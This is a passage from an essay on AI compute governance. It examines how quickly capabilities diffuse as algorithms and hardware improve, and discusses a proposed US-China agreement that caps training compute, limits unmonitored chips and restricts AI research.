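Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest users of computation can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". These users will usually discover a new capability first, which gives governments time to prepare before others can reproduce it. How much time depends on the rates of progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware doubles in value for money every two years, a developer who spends a hundredth as much as the leader will reach the leader's present level in a little over three years.

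This estimate leaves out several factors that Pilz and colleagues discuss. Leading companies keep increasing their spending and no longer publish many of their methods, which lengthens their lead. But if a company releases a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, people with small computers may be able to use the model at once. A threshold on training would not stop them, because they only need to run the model. Some dangerous models may also be small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools might help design biological weapons.

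Another difficulty is that the formula assumes efficiency improves for every budget b, and the forecast above uses the same rate for all of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. If so, capabilities spread to people with very small budgets more slowly than a single rate implies.

The argument would change if the ceiling were nearby, because the leader could no longer pull ahead and everyone else would catch up. This has happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. If a dangerous capability had a similarly low ceiling, the leading companies couldn't rely on better models to defend against it. They could still run more copies of their models, but that would help only where defence isn't much harder than attack.

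### Limiting the search as well as the chips

In 2023 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on treaties about nuclear and chemical weapons. A more detailed proposal of this type comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent AI that is much more capable than people until developers can make it safe. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China with these main limits:

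- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that would make general AI systems more capable or would undermine the monitoring.

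The limit on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on computation alone would fail because algorithms improve about threefold a year, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After a little over four years of algorithmic progress at that rate, they could achieve the same result in a week.

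A consumer card that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 317 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and memory were no obstacle, the card could do an equivalent job in 1.3 years after five years of progress, and in 18 days after eight. How short the job could eventually become depends heavily on how far today's algorithms are from their limit. The card would always need at least three years if better algorithms could reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 100, but would eventually need less than three hours if they could reduce it by a factor of a million.

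Scher and colleagues give two other reasons. Progress can come in jumps, such as the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. And some method other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start. A regulator who lowered the threshold every year in line with the average trend would be unprepared for either.

The proposal restricts S, as defined above. The ideal ceiling of every existing card would stay the same, but people would be much less likely to find the programs that approach it. This makes the rule more robust than a threshold alone, since it doesn't depend on guessing how fast algorithms will improve, but also far more intrusive.

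Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that their agreement would give up useful AI, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They reply that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of an extremely powerful technology, which would be a greater danger to freedom. Only readers who already think such a technology is likely to arrive soon will find this comparison persuasive. They also say that there is no political will for the full agreement, and they propose reaching it in stages.

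Enforcement is also a problem. Scher and colleagues expect to verify the research limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. AI agents weaken this argument. Prime Intellect's experiment used 14,000 chip-hours, which would take 16 chips about five weeks, so a group could repeat that search without exceeding the limit for unmonitored chips, not counting the machines that run the agents. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and wanted the agreement in place before AI could automate much of the research.

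Some critics would go further and dismantle the chips. If large data centres still existed, a country that left the agreement could quickly start a dangerous project, but it might need a decade or more to rebuild the whole industry. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using current AI systems.

Even strict limits on research are effective only if they apply almost everywhere, because a much better program may be enormously expensive to find but costs almost nothing to copy. Once someone publishes such a program, it becomes one of the best existing programs for every card that can run it.
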